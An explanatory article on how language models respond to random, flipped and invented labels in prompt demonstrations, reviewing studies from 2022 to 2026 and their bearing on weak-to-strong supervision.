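# Wrong labels in demonstrations: when language models follow them, and what this means for weak supervision

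## What a wrong label in a demonstration is

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. The user writes a few demonstrations, each an input with its label, then adds a new input without one, and the model supplies the missing label. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, do not change. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the practice in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as a prompt could then hold.

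Some labels in demonstrations may be wrong, because an annotator made a mistake or because another model supplied them. Two papers from 2023 make it hard to say what a model then does. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* found that larger models followed swapped labels in prompts more than small ones did. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* found that when models were trained on a weaker model's labels, the larger ones reproduced fewer of its mistakes. The two papers studied different kinds of wrong labels, and only the second trained models on them.

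### One prompt, five sets of labels

Take a prompt with four film reviews as demonstrations, followed by a fifth review for the model to label: "I left the cinema smiling."

| Review in the prompt | Correct | Random | Flipped | All identical | Systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warm, funny film from start to finish. | positive | negative | negative | positive | positive |
| The plot made no sense and the acting was worse. | negative | negative | positive | positive | negative |
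| I would happily see it again tomorrow. | positive | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Oh good, three more hours of people staring at rain. | negative | positive | positive | positive | positive |

Random labels come from a coin toss. In this draw two of the four are right, as expected on average, and the column holds no information about which reviews are favourable. Flipped labels come from a fixed rule, which here swaps the two words. All four are wrong, yet they carry as much information as the correct ones, since anyone who knows the rule can undo it. Lu and colleagues point out that flipping a randomly chosen half of the labels in a two-label task amounts to random labelling. With three labels, each correct label has two possible wrong replacements, so the experimenter must choose between them. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) used a task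 in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and changed "entailment" to "neutral", "neutral" to "contradiction" and "contradiction" to "entailment".

The all-identical column has as many right labels as the random one, but the prompts are very different. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) lists four things that demonstrations convey: which label goes with which input, what kind of text the inputs are, what the possible labels are, and the format of the exercise. Random labels affect only the first of these, while identical labels also hide that "negative" is a possible answer. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the same label, then tested them on items whose correct label was the other one. Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51 to 86%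 when the labels were balanced.

In the last column, only the sarcastic review has a wrong label, because the labeller read it literally. This fault produces the fewest wrong labels of the four, but they are predictable from the input. A model that picked up the pattern would label ordinary reviews correctly and sarcastic ones incorrectly, so testing it on "I left the cinema smiling" would not reveal the fault. A single sarcastic review marked positive could be a slip, and it would take several to form a pattern. The pattern of errors can matter as much as their number. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested commercial models that return a probability for each option on a list. Wrong labels reduced the accuracy of the main model, Jev, by about 13 points more when they all pointed to one rival option than when they were spread over several.

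### Prompts and weights

Demonstrations affect a model only while they are in the prompt, and they leave its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning uses the same pairs of inputs and labels to adjust the weights so that the model's answers come closer to the labels. The labels then continue to affect its answers to every later prompt, even though they no longer appear there. Fine-tuning also takes more examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands according to Brown and colleagues.

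Whether a model learns to follow wrong labels can depend on whether it sees them in a prompt or is fine-tuned on them. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) includes a puzzle in which the model has to tell whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Prompting alone did very badly on the swapped version, and fine-tuning did much better.

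Models also differ in their training before they see a demonstration. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues a prompt with what would plausibly come next. Burns and colleagues note that the base version of GPT-4 does not readily follow instructions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on tasks phrased as requests, often guided by human ratings. A base model treats wrong labels in a demonstration mainly as a pattern to continue. Instruction tuning gives a model a lot of practice at answering ordinary requests in the ordinary way, which may make it less likely to follow the wrong labels.

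### A new rule or a mistake

Suppose every label in the film prompt is flipped. The user may have done this deliberately, because their software uses "positive" to mean "positive for a complaint". Then the right answer to "I left the cinema smiling" is "negative". Or the user may have wanted ordinary sentiment labels but mixed up the codes 0 and 1 when exporting the file, in which case the right answer is "positive". The prompt is identical in both cases, so no fixed way of treating labels gives the right answer both times. Without a further hint in the prompt, the model can only go by which case is more likely.

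Experimenters determine how a model should treat wrong labels by choosing which answers to count as correct. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) explains that a test with random labels counts the true answer as correct, while a test with flipped labels requires the model to infer the new relation. A model's prior is the answer it tends to give from its training before it sees any demonstration. A model that always followed a good prior would pass the random-label test and fail the flipped-label test.

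New rules are common in real documents such as contracts and technical manuals, which give everyday words local meanings. The user's intention is plain there, but the model's prior still has some influence. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) wrote glossaries that redefined a familiar word, for example "doctor" as "forest", and then asked for a word related to "doctor". One small model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". When the glossary redefined the bland word "class", the ratio was about 19 million. The model preferred the right answer in both cases, so an accuracy score would not have shown the interference. The interference appeared on average in all 11 models Wang tested. For three of the four kinds of redefinition, it grew with the model's ordinary preference for the familiar associated word, such as "hospital". Wang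 found no such relation for words redefined as their opposites, which are the closest to flipped labels.

Some papers study wrong labels that are mistakes. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at subjective tasks such as recognising emotions in text, where human labels vary a good deal. They included the text to be labelled among the demonstrations, along with its human label, so the model could simply have copied the answer. Where the model gave a different label, they treated the human label as an error and replaced it with the model's. In those cases, following the demonstrations would have been the failure. Following mistaken labels can considerably reduce accuracy. When Bodner put plausible wrong labels on 30% of the examples from which prompts drew, six decision models other than Jev lost 12.6 points of accuracy on average.

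Papers use the word "override" in opposite senses. For Lu and colleagues, a model overrides its prior when it adopts flipped labels, and Liu likewise writes of labels that override meaning. In *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026), "semantic override" means that a model uses a term's usual meaning instead of the definition in the prompt, and so overrides the person who wrote the prompt. In research on training, the person or model being overridden is the supervisor. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) uses the term "pseudolabel correction" for cases where a student model learns to correct the supervisor's errors.

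A model can be right to follow the labels in its demonstrations or to set them aside. It *follows the labels* when it answers as the demonstrations imply, even where they are wrong. It *sets the labels aside* when it answers from its prior even though the demonstrations imply something else.

### Measuring how far a model follows

In a test with two equally common labels and every demonstration flipped, accuracy gives a first estimate of following. Let *a* be the model's normal accuracy, with correct demonstrations, and *f* the share of items on which it follows the flipped labels. On the other items, a share of 1 − *f*, it is right as often as usual. Where it follows, it gives the opposite of its usual answer, and so it is right only where it would otherwise have been wrong, which happens at a rate of 1 − *a*. Adding the two parts gives

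accuracy = (1 − *f*)*a* + *f*(1 − *a*) = *a* − *f*(2*a* − 1)

and therefore

*f* = (*a* − accuracy) / (2*a* − 1).

For a model with *a* = 0.9, the divisor is 0.8. If accuracy stays at 0.9 under flipped labels, *f* is 0. An accuracy of 0.5 gives 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and an accuracy of 0.1 gives 0.8/0.8, or 1. Even a model that follows the flipped labels on every item keeps some accuracy, because its ordinary errors flip into correct answers. Lu and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. The formula assumes that the items on which the model follows the flipped labels are neither easier nor harder than the rest. It is useless when *a* is close to 0.5, because the model then has almost no skill to reverse.

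An accuracy of 0.5 is ambiguous. The model may have followed the wrong labels on half the items and ignored them on the rest, guessed throughout, or answered "positive" every time. All of these give *f* = 0.5. Guessing distorts other values too. A model that guesses on 40% of items and answers the rest from its prior gets *f* = 0.2, even though it never followed the wrong labels. Only an accuracy clearly below 0.5 shows that the model followed the wrong labels on some items.

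In Krishna Kumar's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of items from a set of film reviews correctly with eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% with eight flipped ones, which makes *f* about 0.53. The paper concludes that small models cannot flip their labels, mainly because the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped label, which is impossible, so even a model that followed every flipped label would score zero. The 47.4% accuracy is informative, but it fits both half-following and confusion.

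Using more than two labels helps distinguish following from confusion, because a confused model will also give answers that match neither the true label nor the flipped one. When Krishna Kumar had the same model sort news stories into four topics after flipped demonstrations, 43.9% of its answers were correct and 20.8% matched the flip. The remaining 35% matched neither, whereas with correct demonstrations its total error rate was 14%. Confusion evidently caused much of the increase in errors. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) has evidence of real following in older models, whose rate of choosing the wrong label implied by the demonstrations rose steadily and had doubled after 40 demonstrations. One can also measure the probability that the model gives to the flipped label instead of measuring accuracy, as *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*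 (2025) does for a three-label task.

### Recognising a task and learning a rule

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. Later usage of the term "in-context learning" has been less careful. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, notes that practitioners often use the term to mean that the model seems to learn something new.

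Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished two ways a model can use demonstrations. In *task recognition*, the model uses them only to identify a familiar task, then applies its prior. Its prediction depends on which inputs and labels appear, but not on how they are paired. For example, a set of film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough for the model to recognize the task, even if the reviews are mislabeled. In *task learning*, the model learns a new rule from the input-label pairs.

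Invented labels bring out task learning because the model has no prior about them. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a prompt of a dozen lines in which pleasant experiences are labeled "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar". Given "I would not go back to that place", a base model answers "bar".

A model that could only recognize tasks would answer the film prompt the same way under correct, random and flipped labels. A model that could only learn from the demonstrations would reverse its answers under flipped labels and have no pattern to learn from under random ones. Actual models do some of each, and Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that the two abilities compete during training. The boundary between them is also not sharp. Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle new symbols by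 mapping them back onto concepts it already has, which would be a more advanced form of recognition. The same doubt applies to flipped labels, since "sentiment, but reversed" is close to a familiar task.

### Teaching by example when the teacher errs

Burns and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, more than any human can reliably check. People would still have to label some code as safe and some as dangerous, and they would get some of the labels wrong. Their errors would probably be systematic, with reviewers repeatedly missing the same subtle flaws, much as the labeller of the film reviews missed sarcasm. These people are weak supervisors, meaning that they supply the labels but are less capable at the task than the model they teach. Burns and colleagues want the model to learn what the supervisor intends without learning the supervisor's mistakes.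 They score it by how much of the gap it closes between the supervisor's performance and the model's own best performance. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) proposes that weak supervisors criticise answers instead of labelling them.

If the model follows every label, it will pass dangerous code wherever the reviewers did. If it sets labels aside, it may catch some of what they missed, but it may also ignore labels that deliberately forbid a common coding habit, where the reviewers are trying to correct the model's prior. These two cases look the same to the reviewers because the model disagrees with some of their labels in both, and on the hardest cases they have no correct answers to check against.

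## The 2022 dispute over random labels

In February 2022 Min and colleagues reported that language models' answers barely depended on the labels given to the demonstrations in a prompt. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered average scores by five points at most, even in GPT-3, the largest model they tested. Within three months another group ran a similar experiment and found much larger drops. Much of the disagreement arose because the two groups measured different things.

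### Labels by coin toss

Min and colleagues tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion. Five were base models. The sixth, MetaICL, was a version of GPT-2 Large trained further on many tasks laid out as demonstrations. They ran each model in two ways. In the direct method, the experimenters give the model a review and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. In the channel method, they put the label first and compare how probable the review is after each label. The "12 models" in the paper's abstract are the six models, each counted once per method.

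The 26 datasets comprised 16 classification tasks, such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and 10 multiple-choice tasks. For each dataset, the team compared a prompt without demonstrations, one with 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, and one with 16 demonstrations whose labels they picked at random from the task's label set. They repeated this with five draws of demonstrations, but tested the two largest models on only six datasets with three draws. They scored multiple choice by accuracy and classification by macro-F1, which averages the scores for each label so that a rare label counts as much as a common one.

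Models generally did better with correctly labeled demonstrations than with none, and they kept most of that gain when the labels were random. Switching from correct to random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, though MetaICL lost less than one point. Beyond eight demonstrations, scores barely rose with either correct or random labels. Min and colleagues saw this as a further sign that the models were not learning from the pairs, since a model that did should improve with more of them.

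To find out what else in the demonstrations explained the gain, the team started from the random-label prompts and changed one more feature at a time. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences from news sites lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words, so that a remark about a company's revenue might be labelled "unanimity", lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. With the channel method the drop was at most 2 points, probably because a channel model never has to produce the label. The format also mattered, since prompts that listed inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, did about as well as no demonstrations or worse. By contrast, MetaICL with the direct method retained 95% of its gain in classification when the demonstrations were random sentences paired with random labels.

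Min and colleagues concluded that correct demonstrations are "in fact not required". They argued that demonstrations work mainly through task recognition. They wrote that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means picking up the relation between inputs and labels, but allowed that adapting to a format and a set of labels could also count as learning. In practice, a user without labelled data could attach random labels to some inputs and get nearly the full benefit of demonstrations. But demonstrations might not help at all on a task whose rule the model did not already know.

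### What an unchanged average leaves open

A small drop in the average does not show that the models ignored the labels. Random labels follow no rule, so even a model that uses labels to infer one would still classify the next review as it normally does.

Labels that are all wrong make a better test than random ones, at least when there are only two labels, because every label is then flipped. Min and colleagues tried this with MetaICL and GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain in classification, while GPT-J lost nearly 10 points. Both models kept nearly all of their gains in multiple choice, but this is weak evidence about whether they follow wrong labels, since each question has its own set of answers and a wrong answer to one gives no information about the next. Min and colleagues also suspected that MetaICL's extra training had encouraged it to ignore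 how inputs and labels were paired. That leaves GPT-J's classification result as the only one from a base model on a task with fixed labels, and it showed the largest effect.

The averages also combined very different datasets. On sentiment in financial news, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points. On many other datasets, GPT-J and two of the other models, when used with the direct method, did no better than guessing even with correct labels, so there was little room for random labels to lower their scores.

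### Measuring sensitivity to labels

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, reran the experiment on 17 classification datasets and reported each one separately. Their main models were GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, a base model with 20 billion parameters. They varied the percentage of correct labels in the prompt, *s*, from 0 to 100 and fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁*s*

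They call the slope β₁ *sensitivity*. A slope of 0 means wrong labels make no difference to accuracy, and a slope of 1 means accuracy falls by one point for each percentage point drop in correct labels. In their own set-up, the average slope was as high as 0.309. At that rate, accuracy falls by about 31 points when the labels go from all correct to all wrong.

A slope is hard to compare across tasks, because demonstrations help much more on some than on others. Yoo and colleagues therefore added the *ground-truth label effect ratio*, or GLER:

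GLER = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without demonstrations)

They cut the ratio off at 0 and 1. At 0, random labels do as well as correct ones. At 1, they wipe out the whole benefit of the demonstrations, or do even worse. Their accuracies give these ratios for three tasks:

| Task | Model | No demonstrations | Random labels | Correct labels | GLER |
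|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-J | 75.5% | 53.6% | 90.3% | 1 |
| Film reviews | GPT-NeoX | 74.5% | 84.9% | 88.3% | 0.24 |
| Type of question | GPT-NeoX | 21.2% | 42.6% | 67.4% | 0.54 |
| Financial news | GPT-NeoX | 21.9% | 33.6% | 80.2% | 0.80 |

On the same film reviews, random labels removed a quarter of the benefit of demonstrations in one model and made the other far less accurate than it was with none. The GPT-NeoX figure is uncertain, because its accuracy with random labels had a standard deviation of 11 points over five draws. Even so, the results in the table vary too much for a single average to describe them.

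The steepest slope, 0.815 on a hate speech dataset, overstates how much the pairing of inputs and labels matters. GPT-NeoX scored 85.0% there with correct labels and 13.2% when every label was wrong. Yoo and colleagues also shuffled the correct labels among the demonstrations, which destroys the pairing but keeps the number of times each label appears. Accuracy was then 89.5%, the same as a model would score by always giving the most common label. Most of the fall therefore came from label frequencies, because the most common label almost disappears from the prompt when every label is wrong. To correct for this, Yoo and colleagues reran the unbalanced datasets with equal numbers of each label. The average slope fell but was still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J. On other tasks, shuffling lowered accuracy substantially, from 90.3% to 64.0% for GPT-J on film reviews and from 67.4% to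 36.2% for GPT-NeoX on question types.

Most tasks with a slope below 0.1 were ones the models could hardly do. On pairs of medical questions, for example, GPT-J scored 50.9% with correct labels and 50.4% with random ones, both about chance. Sensitivity rose with the number of demonstrations, which Yoo and colleagues varied from 1 to 16. It fell when the prompt spelled out the task, as in "Is the following review positive or negative?", instead of giving only the text and its label. It also fell with the channel method and with a correction for the model's general preference for certain label words. These choices account for part of the disagreement. Yoo and colleagues could reproduce a small effect by using the channel method, macro-F1 and five of the datasets, and a large one by using the direct method, accuracy and all 17.

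Finally, they replaced meaningful labels with letters, numbers or unrelated words, paired consistently with the inputs. Models did better with these prompts than with prompts that had the real label words in random order, so the models must have used the pairing.

### What probabilities reveal

Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for "I left the cinema smiling" after demonstrations with correct labels, and 0.60 after demonstrations with random ones. It is right both times, so its accuracy is unchanged, although it is much less confident after the random labels. The log likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, falls from −0.05 to −0.51.

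In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) used this measure along with entropy, which is zero when a model gives one label all the probability and highest when it gives every label the same probability. They tested LLaMA, LLaMA-2 and Falcon models on nine tasks. A language model predicts every word of a prompt, including the demonstrations' labels, from the words before it. They used these predictions to measure performance after every number of demonstrations, from none to as many as the prompt could hold, in a single run.

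Random labels lowered the log likelihood of LLaMA-2-70B, the strongest model tested, on all nine tasks. The drop ranged from 0.04 to 0.80. On film reviews it was 0.51, so the typical probability of the correct label fell to about 60% of its former value. The log likelihood of smaller models also fell significantly in almost every case where they had done better than guessing when given correct labels. These drops were often not visible in accuracy; on film reviews, only Falcon-40B of the four Falcon models lost much accuracy.

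Kossen and colleagues gave four reasons why Min and colleagues had found so little effect from random labels. Min and colleagues had not looked at probabilities. They had used 16 demonstrations, and the damage from random labels grows with the number of demonstrations. Only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters, and random labels affected larger models more. Some of their tasks may also have been too hard for the models to do better than guess. These points don't make the original figures wrong for a user who gives 16 demonstrations and reads only the top answer, but they do rule out the explanation that the pairing of inputs with labels had no effect on the models.

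Kossen and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a relation it had not seen in training. They used 109 private messages between two of themselves, and the model had to identify which of the two had written each one. The messages had never been public, so no model could have learned either person's writing style in training. All but one of the models did better than guessing, and the LLaMA-2 models improved with size. The models may well have learned in training what identifying an author involves, but they had to learn these two styles from the demonstrations.

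*What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) reports that models learned tasks in which the experimenters had altered the responses, which counts against the idea that demonstrations merely select a task known from training. The models did substantially worse when the experimenters altered the prompts instead, although a general learning procedure should handle both changes. The paper's explanation is that models assemble an unfamiliar task from simple ones they already know.

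Demonstrations also could not fully override the models' prior associations. When Kossen and colleagues flipped the labels, the models learned to predict the flipped labels better than chance, but with less certainty than ordinary ones, and this gap levelled off instead of closing as demonstrations were added. For LLaMA-2-70B, entropy was higher under flipped labels on all nine tasks. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" were equally easy to learn whichever way they were assigned, so the difficulty came from the prior and not from having to learn a new mapping. Telling the model in advance that "negative means positive and positive means negative" helped when there were few demonstrations but made no difference when there were many.

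Kossen and colleagues called the prior's effect permanent. Their evidence is a plateau at the longest prompts the models could take, so they could not check whether many more demonstrations would have closed the gap. They also found that when half the demonstrations followed the ordinary rule and half the flipped one, the models leaned towards the rule whose demonstrations were closer to the question.

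In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) reached a conclusion closer to that of Min and colleagues. They divided the gain from demonstrations into three parts: using one of the permitted labels, giving it in the expected format, and choosing the correct label. In four general-purpose models, demonstrations helped considerably with the first two and very little with the third. This is compatible with the losses that Yoo and Kossen measured, because a model that already knows how to judge film reviews gains little from seeing correct labels, but wrong labels can still make it much less accurate.

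### Invalid steps in worked solutions

In *chain-of-thought prompting*, each demonstration also includes the reasoning that leads to its answer, and the model writes out its own steps before answering. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, asked whether the reasoning in the demonstrations had to be valid. They took the eight solutions in a standard prompt for mathematics word problems and rewrote them by hand with invalid reasoning. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one calculates that the sister has 10 more than Leah, adds 10 to 35, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

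The main model was text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned relative of GPT-3. On 800 problems, it got 15.4% right when the demonstrations showed only answers, 48.5% when they included valid solutions and 39.5% when the solutions were invalid. Even with invalid demonstrations, the model's own reasoning was usually sound when it reached the right answer. Wang and colleagues reported that invalid reasoning preserved 80 to 90% or more of performance, but that figure is a share of the total score, including what the model could score from answer-only demonstrations. Invalid steps preserved about 73% of the improvement that valid steps brought.

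Relevance mattered much more. When the steps dealt with different people and numbers from the question, accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no steps in the prompt. Putting the steps in the wrong order reduced it to 23.1%. As with random labels, the demonstrations seem mainly to have shown the model what an answer should look like.

The parallel is imperfect. Seven of the eight invalid solutions still ended in the right answer, so the prompt had wrong steps but hardly any wrong labels. Each solution also contained a different mistake, so the model had no consistent bad method to pick up, just as random labels have no rule to learn. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a model would do with eight solutions that all contained the same mistake.

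Stronger models were less affected. A newer version, text-davinci-003, scored 54.5% with valid steps and 51.5% with invalid ones. Flan-PaLM, which Google had trained directly on worked solutions to this kind of problem, scored 63.8% with valid steps and 64.4% with invalid ones, and even irrelevant steps did not hurt its performance. Wang and colleagues worried that models with a lot of prior knowledge might overlook information in the prompt that defines the task. If a user had wanted invalid reasoning, perhaps as examples of mistakes, the models would have failed to provide it.

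Later models trained to reason at length can copy too much from a demonstration, even a correct one. According to *From Harm to Help* (2025), this happens when the demonstration and the question share many words. In one case, both problems concerned the digits 1 to 8. The model copied the demonstration's trick of splitting the digits into two groups that add up to about 18, when it should have used the conditions for divisibility by 22.

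### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments give more support to Min and colleagues' claim that format and label set matter than to their claim that correct pairs do not. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which tested language models on detecting illicit advertising, a Mistral model did worse with 32 unlabeled demonstrations than with none, much as Min and colleagues had found. Labeled demonstrations still help. Krishna Kumar found that eight correctly labeled demonstrations raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over eight tasks from 69.5% to 79.3%, with the largest gains where the model had done worst without them.

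The effect of mismatching recordings and labels depends on the task. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) tested two models that take sound as input, Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal, with the labels shuffled so that each recording came with the label of another. The models kept to the required format just as well as before and recognised emotions in speech about as accurately, but their transcriptions became noticeably worse. A transcript has to match its recording word for word, while an emotion label comes from a short list that still appears in the shuffled prompt. The paper concludes that such models mostly do not learn the relation between recording and label, but the transcription result is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

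Wrong labels still hurt performance in text classification. Bodner measured a loss of 3.9 points when 30% of the labels on retrieved examples were wrong at random. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence that the pairing of labels with examples matters. It describes a method in which a model labels a set of examples itself and gets some of the labels wrong. To test whether models simply tolerate errors, the researchers made a second set of labels with the same accuracy but with the errors placed at random. They gave Llama base models long prompts with one set or the other, and the model-generated labels always did substantially better. If the pairing made no difference, the two sets should have performed alike. The researchers suspect that the generated labels did better because they agreed more closely with the model's own understanding of the task.

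By November 2026, *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) treated both sides of the dispute as established. Random labels sometimes have little effect, yet models can learn new pairings from demonstrations and lose accuracy when the pairs are corrupted. The 2025 and 2026 tests that shuffled or randomised labels used open models such as Llama and Qwen, so the size of the effect in the leading commercial models remains uncertain.

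The number of demonstrations in a prompt may be part of the answer. *Seeing the Unseen* reports that prompts with flipped or meaningless labels performed poorly when they contained few demonstrations. In some settings, adding demonstrations brought their performance level with that of prompts with the original labels, and even slightly above it. In another setting, prompts with meaningless labels never reached that level, however many demonstrations they contained.

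## Flipped labels and model size

Flipped labels can show whether a model would adopt a rule that contradicts its prior, which random labels cannot do because they contain no rule. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Jerry Wei, Yifeng Lu and colleagues, March 2023) compares how models of different sizes respond to flipped labels. The largest models mostly followed them, while the smallest mostly did not. Later tests have confirmed this trend within families of similar models. However, small models released since then follow flipped labels more than small models from 2022 did, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

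### Flipping a growing share of the labels

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models. GPT-3 came in four sizes, from about 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM in three, from 8 to 540 billion. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its InstructGPT models, trained to follow instructions, or its Codex models, trained on code, so Wei and colleagues assumed that the order of the model names matched the order of their sizes. The fifth family was Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, which followed flipped labels less than PaLM did.

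Six of their seven tasks had two labels, including classifying film reviews, detecting hate speech and identifying duplicate questions. They left the seventh task, classifying questions by type, out of the flipping experiment because it had six labels. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations per label, 32 in all, written as plain inputs and outputs with no instruction. They used 100 test items per dataset and drew new demonstrations for each item. They then raised the share of flipped labels from 0 to 100%, always scoring the answers against the true labels. When 50% are flipped, the labels are random. When more are flipped, accuracy below 50% suggests that the model is following the demonstrations.

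The accuracy of text-davinci-002, the last InstructGPT model in the series, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when every label was flipped. The formula for the share of items on which a model follows the labels gives

*f* = (0.903 − 0.225) / (2 × 0.903 − 1) = 0.678 / 0.806 ≈ 0.84.

So the model followed the flipped labels on about 84% of items. If it had followed them on all items, its accuracy would have been 9.7%. The 84% estimate assumes the model always answered with one of the two permitted labels. Wei and colleagues note that models sometimes gave other answers, which also lowers accuracy, though this happened mainly with small models.

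PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%. Small models' accuracy changed little and often stayed at or above 50% even when every label was flipped. No GPT-3 model fell clearly below chance, not even davinci, the largest. Wei and colleagues therefore counted all four GPT-3 models as "small". This makes their conclusion partly circular, because they classed a model with 175 billion parameters as small based on the behaviour that size was supposed to explain.

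GPT-3's results are also hard to interpret because davinci was poor at some of the tasks. Even with correct labels, it did no better than guessing at spotting duplicate questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. The largest InstructGPT and Codex models scored over 80% on both. So if davinci's accuracy stays flat as more labels are flipped, it may be ignoring the labels or may be unable to do the task.

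The exception to this pattern was judging whether a sentence was subjective or objective, where flipped labels lowered accuracy in every model family and at every size. Wei and colleagues could not explain this. Models may have a weaker prior about these two label words than about "positive" and "negative", so flipped labels would override it more easily.

### Labels with no meaning

To follow flipped labels, a model has to learn the relation between inputs and labels from the demonstrations, and then use it instead of its prior. In a companion test, Wei and colleagues tested the first step alone by replacing the labels with unrelated words, so that every negative review was labeled "foo" and every positive one "bar". The model's prior about "positive" and "negative" then neither helps nor interferes.

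Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones when the real label words were removed. The difference was largest on the harder tasks. In detecting hate speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another, two of the three Codex models scored close to chance with eight demonstrations per label, while the third, code-davinci-002, scored over 80%. Film reviews were much easier. Even text-ada-001, the first InstructGPT model in the series, scored 80% on them, and the next three scored between 91% and 94%.

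Other unrelated labels, such as numbers, letters and names of fruit, generally worked about as well for code-davinci-002. But when Wei and colleagues replaced every word in the inputs with another word, even the largest models did no better than chance on almost all the tasks. The models therefore still relied on their earlier training to interpret the reviews, and learned from the demonstrations only which new label went with which meaning.

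The most informative case is text-curie-001. On film reviews, it scored 94% when the labels were "foo" and "bar", but gave the flipped labels on only about 20% of items. Both tests used the same reviews and 32 demonstrations. Since the model could learn the relation from the prompt, its failure to follow flipped labels was due to its prior about what the label words meant.

### Recognition stays level while learning grows

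Two months later, Pan and colleagues measured task recognition and task learning separately. They isolated recognition by using random labels, which leave nothing to learn from the input-label pairs. For learning, they used numbers, letters or symbols as labels and never named the task in the prompt. They reassigned these labels for each test item because they had found that models already tend to associate even "0" with "negative".

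They tested GPT-3 and two families of models from Meta, LLaMA and OPT, on 16 datasets with 8, 16 or 32 demonstrations. With random labels, accuracy was much the same at every size and with any number of demonstrations. The smallest GPT-3 model was already about 10 points above guessing with eight. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with model size, and in the larger models it also rose with the number of demonstrations. Small models gained little from extra demonstrations. The GPT-3 results for detecting hateful tweets are an example:

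| GPT-3 model | Demonstrations | Random labels | Abstract labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada, 350 million parameters | 8 | 52% | 51% | 54% |
| ada, 350 million parameters | 32 | 48% | 52% | 53% |
| davinci, 175 billion parameters | 8 | 56% | 55% | 59% |
| davinci, 175 billion parameters | 32 | 57% | 64% | 66% |

Pan and colleagues used only 150 test items per dataset for GPT-3, so differences of a few points in this table could be due to chance. The averages over all 16 datasets show the same pattern more reliably. Learning improved less for judging whether one sentence follows from another than for classifying sentiment, probably because the first task is harder.

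The two papers report different results for davinci. Pan and colleagues found that with 16 demonstrations it did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks it lost more accuracy than any other GPT-3 model when the labels were changed to "foo" and "bar". The difference may be partly because a low score with correct labels is easy to match, and scores on the tweets were low. The tasks and prompts also differed. Wei and colleagues wrote that they did not know why davinci behaved like a small model.

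Min and colleagues found that random labels barely matter, while Wei and colleagues found that flipped labels reverse a large model's answers. A simple sum shows how both results can hold. Let *p* be how strongly the prior favours the true label, and *d* how strongly consistent demonstrations favour the label they imply. When the labels are flipped, *d* counts against the true label. The model chooses the true label when the total is above zero. The invented values below keep *p* at 2, in line with the flat results for recognition, and let *d* grow with model size.

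| Labels in the prompt | Total | Small model (*d* = 0) | Medium model (*d* = 1) | Large model (*d* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | *p* + *d* | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Random | *p* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped | *p* − *d* | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| "foo" and "bar" | *d* | 0 | 1 | 3 |

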